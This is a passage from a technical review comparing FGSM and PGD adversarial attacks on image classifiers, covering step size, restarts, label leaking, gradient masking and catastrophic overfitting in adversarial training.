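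The random start breaks the tie. At (0.4, −0.1) the gradient is (1.3, −0.2), so the features move in opposite directions, and each step makes the next one raise the loss by more. Step 3 would take the first feature to 1.15, but the projection returns it to 1. The second feature keeps changing, which moves the point along the edge of the ball until it reaches the corner.

With these settings, about 88% of random starting points lead to one of the two maxima. The other 12% fail, ending in a two-point cycle like the one in the table. Three independent starts all fail only about once in 600 attempts.

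### Step size and reach

In $k$ steps of size $\alpha$, a feature can move at most $k\alpha$ from its starting value. A run that begins at the original input needs $k\alpha \ge \varepsilon$ to reach the edge of the ball. A run that begins at a random point may have to cross the whole ball, which requires $k\alpha \ge 2\varepsilon$.

PGD can find a lower loss than FGSM if its steps are too few and too small to reach the edge of the allowed region, even when the loss has no curvature that makes the maximum hard to find. In the two-feature example at ε = 0.3, FGSM finds the true maximum of 0.33. PGD with ten steps of 0.01 from the original input reaches only (0.1, 0.1), where the loss is 0.17.

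Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, ran into this with a small neural network that detects intrusions in network traffic. They averaged its accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30, measured in standard deviations of each feature. The average was 71.3% under FGSM but 76.1% under ten-step PGD with α = 0.01, so PGD appeared to be the weaker attack. They then varied the step size and kept the number of steps at ten:

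| α | Reach in ten steps | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 77.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 76.1% |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 72.4% |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 67.9% |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 67.4% |

PGD overtook FGSM once its steps could cover a total distance greater than the largest budget. It had fallen short at the larger budgets because ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.10, too little to reach the edge of the ball. Rajhans and Khawarev instead blame the projection at small budgets, and treat the ten steps as adding up to 0.30. But at small budgets the projection leaves a feature on the edge of the ball, exactly where FGSM puts it. Their recommended fix, α = ε/$k$, lets the steps cover just enough distance for a run that starts at the original input and never changes direction. A run from a random start needs up to twice as much.

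Published settings differ widely in reach:

| Attack | Step size | Steps | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, BIM at ε = 8 | 1 | 10 | 1.25ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training, ε = 8 | 2 | 7 | 1.75ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, tests at many budgets | ε/40 | 100 | 2.5ε |
| Durgule | ε/4 | 20 | 5ε |
| Doldo and colleagues | ε/4 | 1,000 | 250ε |

Kurakin and colleagues chose their number of steps so that the attack could just reach the edge with a manageable amount of computation, which was reasonable for a method that starts at the original image. With a random start, the seven steps of 2 that Mądry and colleagues used in training can't take a pixel across its whole interval of 16. In their later tests they set the reach to 2.5ε, so that the attack could get to the edge from any starting point and still search along it. For MNIST, at ε = 0.3, they used 40 steps of 0.01,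 a reach of 0.4. This is enough for most MNIST pixels, which are black or white, because clipping halves their interval from 0.6 to 0.3.

A feature can move at most $k\alpha$, and it moves much less if its gradient keeps changing sign. If the sign were random at each step, 100 steps would typically move the feature about 10α from its start instead of 100α. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) uses this random-walk estimate to choose step sizes, after finding that some standard choices left the changes well short of ε, so that the budget tested was in effect smaller than intended. An evaluator can detect such a shortfall by comparing the size of the final change with ε.

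Very large steps waste the iterations in another way. With α = 2ε, the first step moves every feature to an edge of its interval. Each later step either leaves a feature there or moves it to the opposite edge, so the attack only reaches corners. In the two-feature example at ε = 1, a run from the original input would alternate between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the losses are −1 and −5.

The best step size lies between these extremes and depends on the norm and the model. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compared six sizes, from ε down to ε/75, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, running 150 steps from each of ten random starts. On average, ε/10 worked best for L∞ budgets and ε/4 for L2. Doldo and colleagues chose ε/4 for L∞ but noted that it wasn't the best for every model they tested. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD removes the need to choose a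 step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, and when progress stalls, it halves them and resumes from the best point so far.

### When to stop, and what restarts add

Once the model misclassifies an input, further steps don't change the measured robust accuracy. Doldo and colleagues point out that three popular software libraries still run all $k$ steps on every image. Stopping early saves a lot of computation. Across 12 robust models for ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the median successful attack took only two or three steps. A few images took far more, so evaluators often allow 1,000.

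Nearly all the computation then goes to images on which the attack keeps failing. Doldo and colleagues found that many of these runs end in cycles, as the run from (0, 0) does in the table above. With a fixed step size and no randomness after the start, the next point depends only on the current one. If the attack returns to an earlier point, it will repeat the same path forever, so the evaluator can stop without changing the result. Stopping early saved about 90% of the steps on four of the five ImageNet models, but less than 2% on two of the CIFAR-100 models, where cycles rarely formed within the limit.

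Unlike the cycle in the two-feature example, the cycles in real networks occurred only on the boundary of the ball. They typically arise when the loss is still rising towards a point outside the ball. The projection then holds some pixels at the edge while others step back and forth around the values that would give the highest loss there.

Once PGD enters a cycle, more steps from the same start are useless, but the image isn't necessarily robust. The run from (0, 0) has settled into its cycle by step 3, with a loss of at most 0.31, although the maximum loss in the ball is 3. A flat loss curve doesn't prove robustness either. Durgule recorded the loss during 20-step attacks on small networks that classify pictures of clothing, and took the flattening curves as a sign that 20 steps were enough. They were enough for those runs, but each run had only one starting point.

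Restarts test whether the attack would have been stronger from another starting point. On Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network, increasing the number of starts from one to 20 lowered accuracy under 40-step PGD from 93.2% to 90.4%. The effect is usually smaller on larger images. Doldo and colleagues gave each image 500 steps in total and compared an uninterrupted run with one that jumped to a new random point whenever it detected a cycle. On seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, the jumps lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points.

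Restarts seem to affect comparisons between models less than they affect the accuracy figures themselves. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, going from one restart to five barely changed how 20 image encoders ranked under ten-step PGD, with a rank correlation above 0.97. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), using three random starts per image raised the attack's success rate on both ordinary image models and versions with a modified attention mechanism, and the modified models remained at least as vulnerable. One start may therefore be enough to tell which of two similar models is more robust, but a published robust accuracy should be based on several, since each additional successful attack brings the figure closer to the true value.

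### The case for PGD as a universal first-order attack

A first-order attack uses gradients but no second derivatives. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no such attack would find much higher losses than PGD does. If they are right, a model that resists PGD will resist every attack that relies on gradients, including those not yet invented. They called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary for this reason.

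The claim is surprising because the loss can have many separate peaks inside the ball. To test how much the choice of peak matters, they took five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and one ordinary and one adversarially trained network for each dataset. They started PGD from 100,000 uniformly random points in the L∞ ball around each image and ran it until the loss stopped rising.

The final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers, and were much lower on the adversarially trained networks than on the ordinary ones. But the runs ended about as far apart as one would expect of two random points in the ball, and their changes to the image were nearly at right angles to one another. Between two end points the loss fell and then rose again, but its lowest value was still well above the loss at a random point.

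The two-feature example has a simple version of this landscape. Its maxima at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both have a loss of 3 and are as far apart as two permitted points can be. On the straight line between them, the loss at $(t, -t)$ is $3t^2$, which falls to 0 in the middle. Because the two maxima are equally high, an attacker needs to reach only one of them. Mądry and colleagues argue that real networks are similar, with many maxima of about equal loss, so it hardly matters which one PGD reaches.

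In the experiments, some of the changes PGD found also pointed against the gradient at the original image, so FGSM's linear approximation would have predicted a fall in the loss. Mądry and colleagues plotted the loss along straight lines from five CIFAR-10 images to their FGSM and PGD examples. Close to the original image, the loss sometimes rose faster in the FGSM direction, but at the edge of the ball it was always higher in the PGD direction.

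As further support, Mądry and colleagues cite their robust networks, which were trained against PGD but also held up against the other attacks they tried. They compare the idea to modern cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it. A model might likewise count as robust if no practical method can find its adversarial examples, even though some exist. The analogy is loose, because cryptographers rely on specific problems that they have spent decades trying to solve, while the evidence here is that one search method kept finding peaks of similar height in the loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the computational complexity of many machine learning problems is still poorly understood.

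They also concede that their experiment can't rule out isolated maxima with much higher losses, and only suggests that first-order methods would struggle to find them. Even 100,000 starts are few in a space with so many dimensions. Suppose PGD reaches one such maximum only if 17 particular pixel values start in the upper half of their intervals, while the other 3,055 values in a CIFAR-10 image can start anywhere. On average, one random start in 131,072 meets that condition, so 100,000 starts would miss the maximum about 47% of the time.

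All 100,000 runs also maximised the same loss with the same kind of step, so anything that makes one run fail may make the rest fail too. The experiment is good evidence that more random starts would have added little on those networks. It is weaker evidence about attacks that maximise a different function or choose their steps differently, and later attacks of both kinds have found adversarial examples that PGD missed.

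## How far the two attacks differ on image classifiers

On most image classifiers, a well-configured PGD attack lowers accuracy more than FGSM does. The gap ranges from a fraction of a percentage point to more than 40 points, depending largely on how large a perturbation is allowed and whether the model was trained to resist attacks.

### An ordinary network at six budgets

In *Evasion Attacks*, Parker Hummel, Ryne Skabo and Muhammad Abusaqer ran both attacks on the same MNIST classifier, a small convolutional network that they trained on ordinary images for two passes through the training set. It classified 98.63% of the unmodified test images correctly. PGD took 20 steps of 0.01 from one random starting point. The last column of the table divides the accuracy lost under FGSM by the accuracy lost under PGD.

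| ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Gap in points | FGSM's damage relative to PGD's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 97.67% | 97.58% | 0.09 | 91% |
| 0.05 | 95.03% | 93.90% | 1.13 | 76% |
| 0.10 | 84.62% | 75.14% | 9.48 | 60% |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% | 27.73 | 58% |
| 0.20 | 27.89% | 6.02% | 21.87 | 76% |
| 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% | 1.31 | 99% |

Accuracy under both attacks starts at 98.63% and ends near zero, so the gap between them can only be large at intermediate values of ε. At ε = 0.02, very few images are close enough to a decision boundary for either attack to push them across. Even PGD lowered accuracy by only about one point, so the gap couldn't have been larger than that. At ε = 0.30, the budget is large enough for FGSM's single step to fool the network on almost every image, so PGD can lower accuracy only slightly further. At the budgets in between, many images have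 adversarial examples that FGSM's step misses.

FGSM's linear approximation also becomes less accurate as ε grows, which probably explains why its damage falls from 91% to 58% of PGD's before rising again.

The gap in percentage points also depends on how steeply accuracy falls as the budget grows. Interpolation between the rows suggests that PGD lowers accuracy to 50% at a budget of about 0.13, and FGSM at about 0.17. FGSM therefore needs a budget only about 28% larger, but accuracy drops so fast around ε = 0.15 that the two attacks differ by 28 points there. An evaluator who tested only at ε = 0.30 would conclude that they are nearly equivalent.

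At a budget of 0.15, accuracy under PGD ranged only from 32.36% to 32.54% over five random starts, so a lucky start doesn't explain the large gap between FGSM and PGD. Keeping the worst result for each image could only lower accuracy under PGD and widen the gap.

### Whether PGD ran at full strength

Twenty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.20, which may be too little at the larger budgets. The paper doesn't examine this, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose the attack needs to push a pixel to one edge of its permitted interval. A uniform random start puts the pixel anywhere from 0 to 2ε away from that edge, so the share of pixels that can get there in 20 steps is

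$$\min\left(1, \; \frac{0.20}{2\varepsilon}\right)$$

With PGD, every pixel can reach the limit of its allowed change at ε = 0.10, but only two thirds can at 0.15, half at 0.20 and one third at 0.30. FGSM covers the full distance in its single step.

The calculation leaves out clipping, which halves the interval of a black or white pixel. Twenty steps are enough to cross the halved interval at ε = 0.15 and just about enough at ε = 0.20, so at these values they fall clearly short only for the grey pixels along the edges of pen strokes. At ε = 0.30 they also fall short for many black pixels, since one that starts at 0 can't get beyond 0.20.

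The accuracy figures under PGD at the larger budgets may therefore be too high, which would make the gaps between the two attacks too small. The possible error is small at ε = 0.30, where PGD left only 0.41% of the images correctly classified, so even a perfect attack would widen the gap from 1.31 points to no more than 1.72. At ε = 0.20, the gap could widen from 21.87 points to at most 27.89.

### Ordinary networks on photographs

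FGSM was nearly as strong as PGD at the largest MNIST budget, but it may not be on photographs. On the ordinary ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues tested, FGSM's error rate hardly changed as the budget grew sixteenfold. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) tested a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, at ε = 0.1, more than six times the usual ImageNet budget. Accuracy fell from 81.48% to 17.09% under FGSM and to 2.00% under ten-step PGD. The PGD steps added up to exactly ε, so a longer attack might have lowered accuracy further.

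Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, show a similar gap. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) compares two of them with two convolutional networks:

| Network | Unmodified images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 67.28% | 15.45% | 0.01% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 80.10% | 52.46% | 9.67% |
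| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 80.00% | 46.78% | 5.12% |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 78.83% | 48.21% | 6.30% |

The two attacks don't seem to have had the same budget. The paper reports the peak signal-to-noise ratio between the attacked images and the originals, which is higher for smaller changes. The ratio is about 14 decibels for FGSM and 38 for PGD, corresponding to typical changes of about 0.19 and 0.013 per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. With equal L∞ budgets, the two values should be much closer, because both attacks push most pixels to or near the limit.

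If those distortion figures are right, FGSM did less damage than PGD with about fifteen times as much change. The comparison is still useful because a larger L∞ ball contains every smaller one around the same image, so FGSM's budget would almost certainly allow the adversarial examples that PGD found. FGSM left ViT-B/16 with an accuracy of 46.78%, while PGD's examples show that the worst-case accuracy at FGSM's budget is at most 5.12%. The gap between FGSM's result and the worst case is then at least 41 points, though this budget is far larger than those in normal use.

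### Networks trained with PGD

The gap between FGSM and PGD is usually much smaller on networks trained to resist PGD. Mądry and colleagues published these accuracies for their own networks in 2017. Later models are far more robust, so the accuracies are now mainly of historical interest.

| | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
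| PGD, shorter attack | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, longer attack | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 starts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

On CIFAR-10, the gap between the two attacks is 6.1 points with seven-step PGD and 10.3 points with 20-step PGD. The gap was nearly 38 points on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked at half this budget.

PGD training narrows the gap between the two attacks because it tends to make the loss closer to linear, so steps after the first add less. Most images are vulnerable to both attacks or to neither, and relatively few are vulnerable only to PGD.

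Even when the two attacks give accuracies only a few points apart, FGSM can greatly underestimate the damage. On the MNIST network, FGSM lowered accuracy by 3.2 points and the strongest PGD attack lowered it by 9.5, so FGSM did only about a third of the damage. An evaluator relying on FGSM would report an error rate of 4.4%, although PGD showed it to be at least 10.7%. On CIFAR-10, FGSM did about three quarters of the damage. The loss has more room to curve within the much larger MNIST budget, which may explain the difference.

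In more recent work, the gap on robust networks also grows with the budget. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, trained 6,466 small architectures on CIFAR-10 with seven-step PGD. For the architecture with the best average robustness, accuracy at ε = 3/255 was 69.8% under FGSM and 69.2% under 20-step PGD. At 8/255 the figures were 53.7% and 48.2%, so the gap grew from 0.6 to 5.5 points. They scaled PGD's step size with the budget, so its reach was 2.5ε in both tests and can't explain the growth.

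Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, found the same trend on a Swin transformer, a vision transformer that compares patches within local windows. They started from a network already trained to be robust on ImageNet and fitted a new final layer to other photographs, separately for each budget. At 4/255 and 8/255, FGSM and seven-step PGD made similar changes to the images. At larger budgets, the changes pointed in increasingly different directions, and FGSM reached a smaller fraction of PGD's loss. Because each budget had its own model, differences between the models could explain some of the trend.

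For some combinations of model and budget, FGSM and PGD are almost equally strong. Teymourian and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 using single-step attacks, and measured an accuracy of 25.41% under FGSM and 25.39% under ten-step PGD. AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks, lowered accuracy further, to 21.91%, so both figures overstated the model's robustness. The transformer's accuracy on clean images was only 38.04%. Other models trained on single-step attacks behave very differently.

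Even after PGD training, one step may not be enough. Durgule trained two copies of a small clothing classifier with PGD, one at ε = 0.1 and one at ε = 0.2, and compared the gradients at successive steps of an attack. Early in the attack, the average cosine between them was 0.76 for the first network but only 0.20 for the second. The lower value suggests that FGSM, which uses only the first gradient, may be a weak test of the second network, but Durgule didn't run FGSM.

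### When FGSM ranks models as PGD does

Researchers often want to know which of several models is more robust. FGSM ranks two models in the same order as PGD as long as its overestimates of their accuracy differ by less than their PGD accuracies do. Suppose model A has an accuracy of 50% under PGD and model B has 45%. If FGSM adds 6 points to A and 8 to B, A still ranks first, at 56% to 53%. If it adds 15 points to B instead, B ranks first, at 60% to 56%.

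Wu and colleagues provide the largest test of this condition. They compared the rankings of their 6,466 PGD-trained architectures with rankings from *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023), in which Jung, Lukasik and Keuper attacked ordinarily trained networks of the same designs. The table gives Spearman rank correlations on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

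| Rankings compared | PGD-trained networks | Ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM accuracy and PGD accuracy | 0.998 | 0.487 |
| Clean accuracy and FGSM accuracy | 0.989 | 0.891 |
| Clean accuracy and PGD accuracy | 0.985 | 0.322 |

FGSM ranked the PGD-trained networks in almost the same order as PGD did, but its ranking of the ordinary networks was much closer to their ranking by clean accuracy. An evaluator who used FGSM to pick the most robust ordinary network would mostly be picking the one that was most accurate on unmodified images.

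Two features of the tests on ordinary networks may have lowered the correlation to 0.487. Jung and colleagues describe FGSM as raising the loss for the correct class and PGD as targeting the class the network gave the lowest probability, so the attacks differed in more than the number of steps. PGD also leaves ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with almost no accuracy at this budget. If one network still classifies 10 of 10,000 images correctly and another classifies 30, their order means little. Comparing ordinary networks at a smaller budget, where PGD leaves a reasonable number of correct answers, would be more informative.

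The correlation of 0.998 covers such a wide range of architectures that it doesn't prove FGSM can separate the best few. Clean accuracy alone gives 0.985, which suggests that some of the 6,466 architectures are simply better than others at everything. But Wu and colleagues also ran automated searches for a robust architecture, and the results suggest that FGSM can separate the best few fairly well. Their best search method reached an average PGD accuracy of 48.1% whether it used FGSM or PGD to compare candidates. Searching by clean accuracy gave 47.8%, and the architecture with the best average robustness had 48.2%.

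Agreement between FGSM and PGD on a few ordinary models is limited evidence and can be misleading. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* tests four networks, which rank in the same order under both attacks, with ResNet-50 first and ResNet-18 last. Under AutoAttack, ResNet-50 comes last. This is only weak evidence that the first order was wrong, because the four AutoAttack results are within about three points of one another and AutoAttack changed the images less than the other attacks did.

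FGSM seems to be better at ranking images within a model. *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (2023) measured how large a change each CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image needed before a classifier got it wrong. It reports a very strong rank correlation between the sizes FGSM needed and those needed by BIM, the iterative attack without a random start. FGSM may therefore need larger changes than BIM but still identify the same images as fragile.

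Even when FGSM and PGD agree, both can make the wrong model look more robust. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) scored 326 ImageNet models in *Beyond Accuracy* by dividing each model's accuracy under each attack by its clean accuracy and taking the geometric mean of the two results. This score had a rank correlation of 0.64 with robustness under AutoAttack. One group of 19 networks, trained for an unusually long time but not on adversarial examples, averaged 0.47 on the combined score and 0.05 under AutoAttack. FGSM alone can't explain the high score, because even if it had done no damage, a geometric mean of 0.47 would require PGD to leave 0.47², or 22%, of the clean accuracy intact.

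The choice of attack can also affect which architecture a search selects. In *$A^{3}D$* (2022), a random search guided by FGSM found an architecture with 41.6% accuracy under a stronger attack, while a search guided by the stronger attack found one with 49.4%. By contrast, FGSM did as well as PGD in the searches by Wu and colleagues, but they measured success by PGD accuracy.

The budget can matter more to a comparison than the choice between FGSM and PGD. Under PGD, Durgule's two PGD-trained networks have similar accuracies at ε = 0.1 (73.0% and 75.3%) but very different ones at ε = 0.2 (8.4% and 68.2%). *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) plots the accuracy of 55 ImageNet models, including convolutional networks and transformers, over a range of budgets rather than at a single one.

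## Models trained on single-step attacks, where PGD reverses the verdict

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on examples from Step-LL, a single-step attack that targets the least likely class. At ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale, the network was 73.9% accurate under Step-LL, compared with 29.5% for a normally trained network. Under an iterative version of the same attack, the Step-LL-trained network was only 1.5% accurate. An evaluator who ran only Step-LL would conclude that the training had nearly solved the problem, even though almost every image still had an adversarial example within that ε.

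Kurakin and colleagues replaced half the images in each training batch with Step-LL examples computed against the network's current weights. They had noticed that a network trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that ε, so they drew a new ε of up to 16 for each image. The iterative attack took 20 steps at the largest ε.

| ε | Step-LL, trained network | Iterative attack, trained network | Iterative attack, ordinary network |
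|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.5% | 29.1% | 23.3% |
| 4 | 74.0% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 74.5% | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 73.9% | 1.5% | 0.7% |

At ε = 16, the training raised accuracy by 44.4 points under Step-LL and by 0.8 points under the iterative attack. Under BIM, the trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one, at 23.2% against 25.9%. Accuracy under Step-LL hardly changes as the budget grows eightfold, and even rises a little at first. This is also a warning sign, because a larger budget could not raise accuracy under a perfect attack.

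Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, but this did not make their models more robust, and they suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. Mądry and colleagues then made PGD training work on the smaller images of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM to both train and test a network, it classified attacked images more accurately than unmodified ones.

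| Attack used in training and testing | Unmodified | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-LL | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |

At ε = 8, the attack raised accuracy by 12.1 points, so it must have corrected the network's answer on at least 12.1% of the images.

Kurakin and colleagues call the cause label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the loss, and the gradient always contains a part that lowers the correct class's score, so the perturbation depends on the label. Suppose a network mistakes a photograph of a husky for a malamute. Given the label "husky", FGSM adds a pattern meant to lower the husky score. If the network has seen many such patterns during training, always paired with the label "husky", the pattern becomes evidence for the right answer that the network couldn't get from the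 photograph.

A label counts as leaked if the network is right about an adversarial example made with the true label but wrong about the corresponding one made without it. By this definition, the MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM examples leaked 79 labels out of 10,000 at ε = 0.3. The attack caused far more errors than leaking corrected, which explains why nobody had noticed the leak.

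The effect vanished when Kurakin and colleagues used an attack that doesn't need the true label. It also vanished with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to recognise. They therefore advise against evaluating robustness with FGSM in its usual form, and suggest replacing the true label with the network's own prediction. This change removes the leak but doesn't make a single-step test reliable. An iterative attack still reduced the accuracy of the network trained on Step-LL to 1.5%, even though that network had no access to leaked labels.

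### How training can weaken the attack

Tramèr and colleagues explain this failure by looking at what single-step training minimises:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \, L\big(\theta,\; x_{\text{FGSM}}(\theta),\; y\big)$$

The weights $\theta$ appear twice because they determine both the attacked image and the loss on it. Training can therefore reach a low loss either by making the network robust throughout the ball or by changing the gradient so that FGSM produces harmless perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome a degenerate minimum and compare it to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer didn't intend.

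A two-class example shows how both outcomes can have the same training loss. Let $t$ be the distance from an image along its FGSM direction, in units of 1/255, and let the loss start out as $0.2 + 0.1t$. A full step of 8 gives a loss of 1.0, at which the correct class has a probability of 0.37 and the answer is wrong. Training could flatten the line, so that the loss stays at 0.2 the whole way. It could also bend the line into

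$$0.2 + 0.8t - 0.1t^2$$

The loss at $t = 8$ is again 0.2, so the training loss is equally low. But at $t = 4$ the loss is 1.8 and the correct class's probability is only 0.17, so the network misclassifies an image at half the permitted distance. The bent curve is also eight times as steep at the original image. FGSM's linear approximation predicts a loss of 6.6 at the end of the step, where the actual loss is 0.2.

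This is an example of gradient masking, even though the gradient has grown rather than shrunk. Tramèr and colleagues found the same in the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. Its average gradient norm was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for an ordinary network of the same design, so the loss had not become flat around the images. The average cosine between the single-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02, so the first gradient was almost no help in predicting where a longer search would end up. Step-LL reached only 7% of the loss that an iterative attack found, compared with 19% on the ordinary network.

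Perturbations computed on the trained network also did less damage to other, undefended networks. This is further evidence that the training had weakened the attack, not just made one network more resistant to it.

### A random step before the gradient

If the loss is distorted mainly in a small region around each image, an attacker can leave that region before computing the gradient. R+FGSM, the variant that Tramèr and colleagues proposed, does this with a random step of size α:

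$$x' = x + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(r), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x', y)\big)$$

Each entry of $r$ comes from a normal distribution, so every pixel moves up or down by α with equal probability. The attack still computes only one gradient. With α = ε/2, the setting they used, a pixel moves the full distance ε if the random and gradient steps have the same sign, and returns to its original value if they have opposite signs. If the two signs are unrelated, about half of the pixels don't change, so the attack leaves much of the perturbation budget unused.

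It was still far stronger than the ordinary single step. The table gives error rates for ImageNet networks at a budget of 16/256, using Step-LL, its randomised version, and an iterative version with two steps of ε/2. Both networks misclassify 22.0% of unmodified images.

| Network | Step-LL | R+Step-LL | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Trained on Step-LL | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |

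The randomised attack replaces the first gradient step of the two-step attack with a random step. This weakens the attack on the ordinary network, as expected, but strengthens it on the network trained on single-step attacks. On that network, a first step along the gradient at the original image therefore helps the attack less than a random step does.

The random step in R+FGSM is a useful check, but training can also make a network resist it. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on R+FGSM examples until it classified more than 90% of them correctly, but its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 18.0%.

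### FGSM training on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues compared ordinary training, FGSM training and PGD training on the same architectures. These are the accuracies of their wider CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255:

| Training | Unmodified | FGSM | R+FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
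| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network is the best of the three by 39 points under FGSM, but it is the worst under seven-step PGD, behind even the network trained without any attack.

R+FGSM makes almost no difference here, although a similar randomised attack had exposed the ImageNet network's weakness. This may be because the distorted region extends further from each image, or because of label leaking. The network's accuracy under FGSM, 95.1%, is higher than its clean accuracy, so it leaks labels, and R+FGSM also uses the true label. The randomised attack on ImageNet was a version of Step-LL, which doesn't use the true label.

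Mądry and colleagues suggest that label leaking is a sign that a network lacks the capacity to fit both the original and the attacked images. Their results support this on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, at ε = 0.3, accuracy under FGSM exceeded clean accuracy by 7.0 points for one FGSM-trained network and by 3.0 for a larger one. On CIFAR-10, the gap was 3.5 points for the narrower network and 4.8 for the wider one. All four networks had zero accuracy under PGD.

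### The collapse, batch by batch

FGSM training often works at first, which the final accuracies don't show. A network can gain real robustness over many passes through the data (epochs), then lose nearly all of it within one epoch while still resisting FGSM. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked it in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255. In all three runs, robustness collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. In one run, accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch.

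Pan then saved the weights every 25 to 100 batches to see what happened within that epoch, which has about 383 batches. The process has four stages:

1. At first the loss is close to linear across the ball. FGSM and PGD find similar perturbations, so training on FGSM examples makes the network more robust to both.
2. The loss begins to curve. Over 200 to 300 batches, the cosine between the FGSM direction and the PGD direction falls from 0.79 to 0.32, while accuracy under PGD still holds.
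3. Robustness collapses within about 75 batches, a fifth of an epoch. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% and the cosine fell from 0.82 to zero. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.
4. FGSM no longer finds perturbations that do any harm. The network is now in effect training on clean images, and nothing in the training loss pushes it back.

The collapse affects some images earlier than others. About 16% of the images that the network had classified robustly became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. These tended to be the images on which the correct class had the smallest lead over the next-highest-scoring class. In a second, independently trained network, images became vulnerable in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

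A weak iterative attack can miss the collapse. As PGD-10 broke the model, robust accuracy measured with Pan's PGD-3 rose to 86%. PGD-3 took three steps of 2/255, which add up to 6/255, so a run from the original image couldn't reach the edge of the ball. This makes PGD-3 a poor test, but it can't explain the rise, because the attack's settings stayed the same throughout. More likely, the distorted loss made the first few gradients misleading, and three steps were too few to recover. An evaluator who adds a short PGD test to an FGSM evaluation may therefore gain nothing.

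### Competing explanations

The degenerate minimum explains why a collapsed network can have a low training loss, but not why the network first becomes robust during training and then suddenly loses that robustness.

Pan argues that the training loss barely changes between the robust network and the collapsed one. To test this, Pan kept a running average of the weights, in which each batch contributes 0.05%. The averaged network kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout the collapse. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the FGSM attack at each point. After the collapse, 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared along this line, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. On this account, the weights drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss, so gradient descent doesn't bring them back.

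The flat path was measured directly and is the strongest part of the argument. The claim that the weights drift along it by chance is weaker. Pan's mathematical argument for using the average assumes that the drift has no consistent direction, but Pan concedes that this assumption fails for plain FGSM training, where the drift eventually moves the average too. Pan measured the collapse in plain FGSM training, so something must push the weights in a consistent direction there, even if only weakly.

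The final training losses suggest that a network can fit its training data far better by disabling the attack than by withstanding it. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, the narrower CIFAR-10 network ended with a training loss of 0.0115 under FGSM training and 1.11 under PGD training. The two accounts are compatible if the loss barely changes as the network leaves the robust region and falls substantially only later, once the network no longer faces an effective attack.

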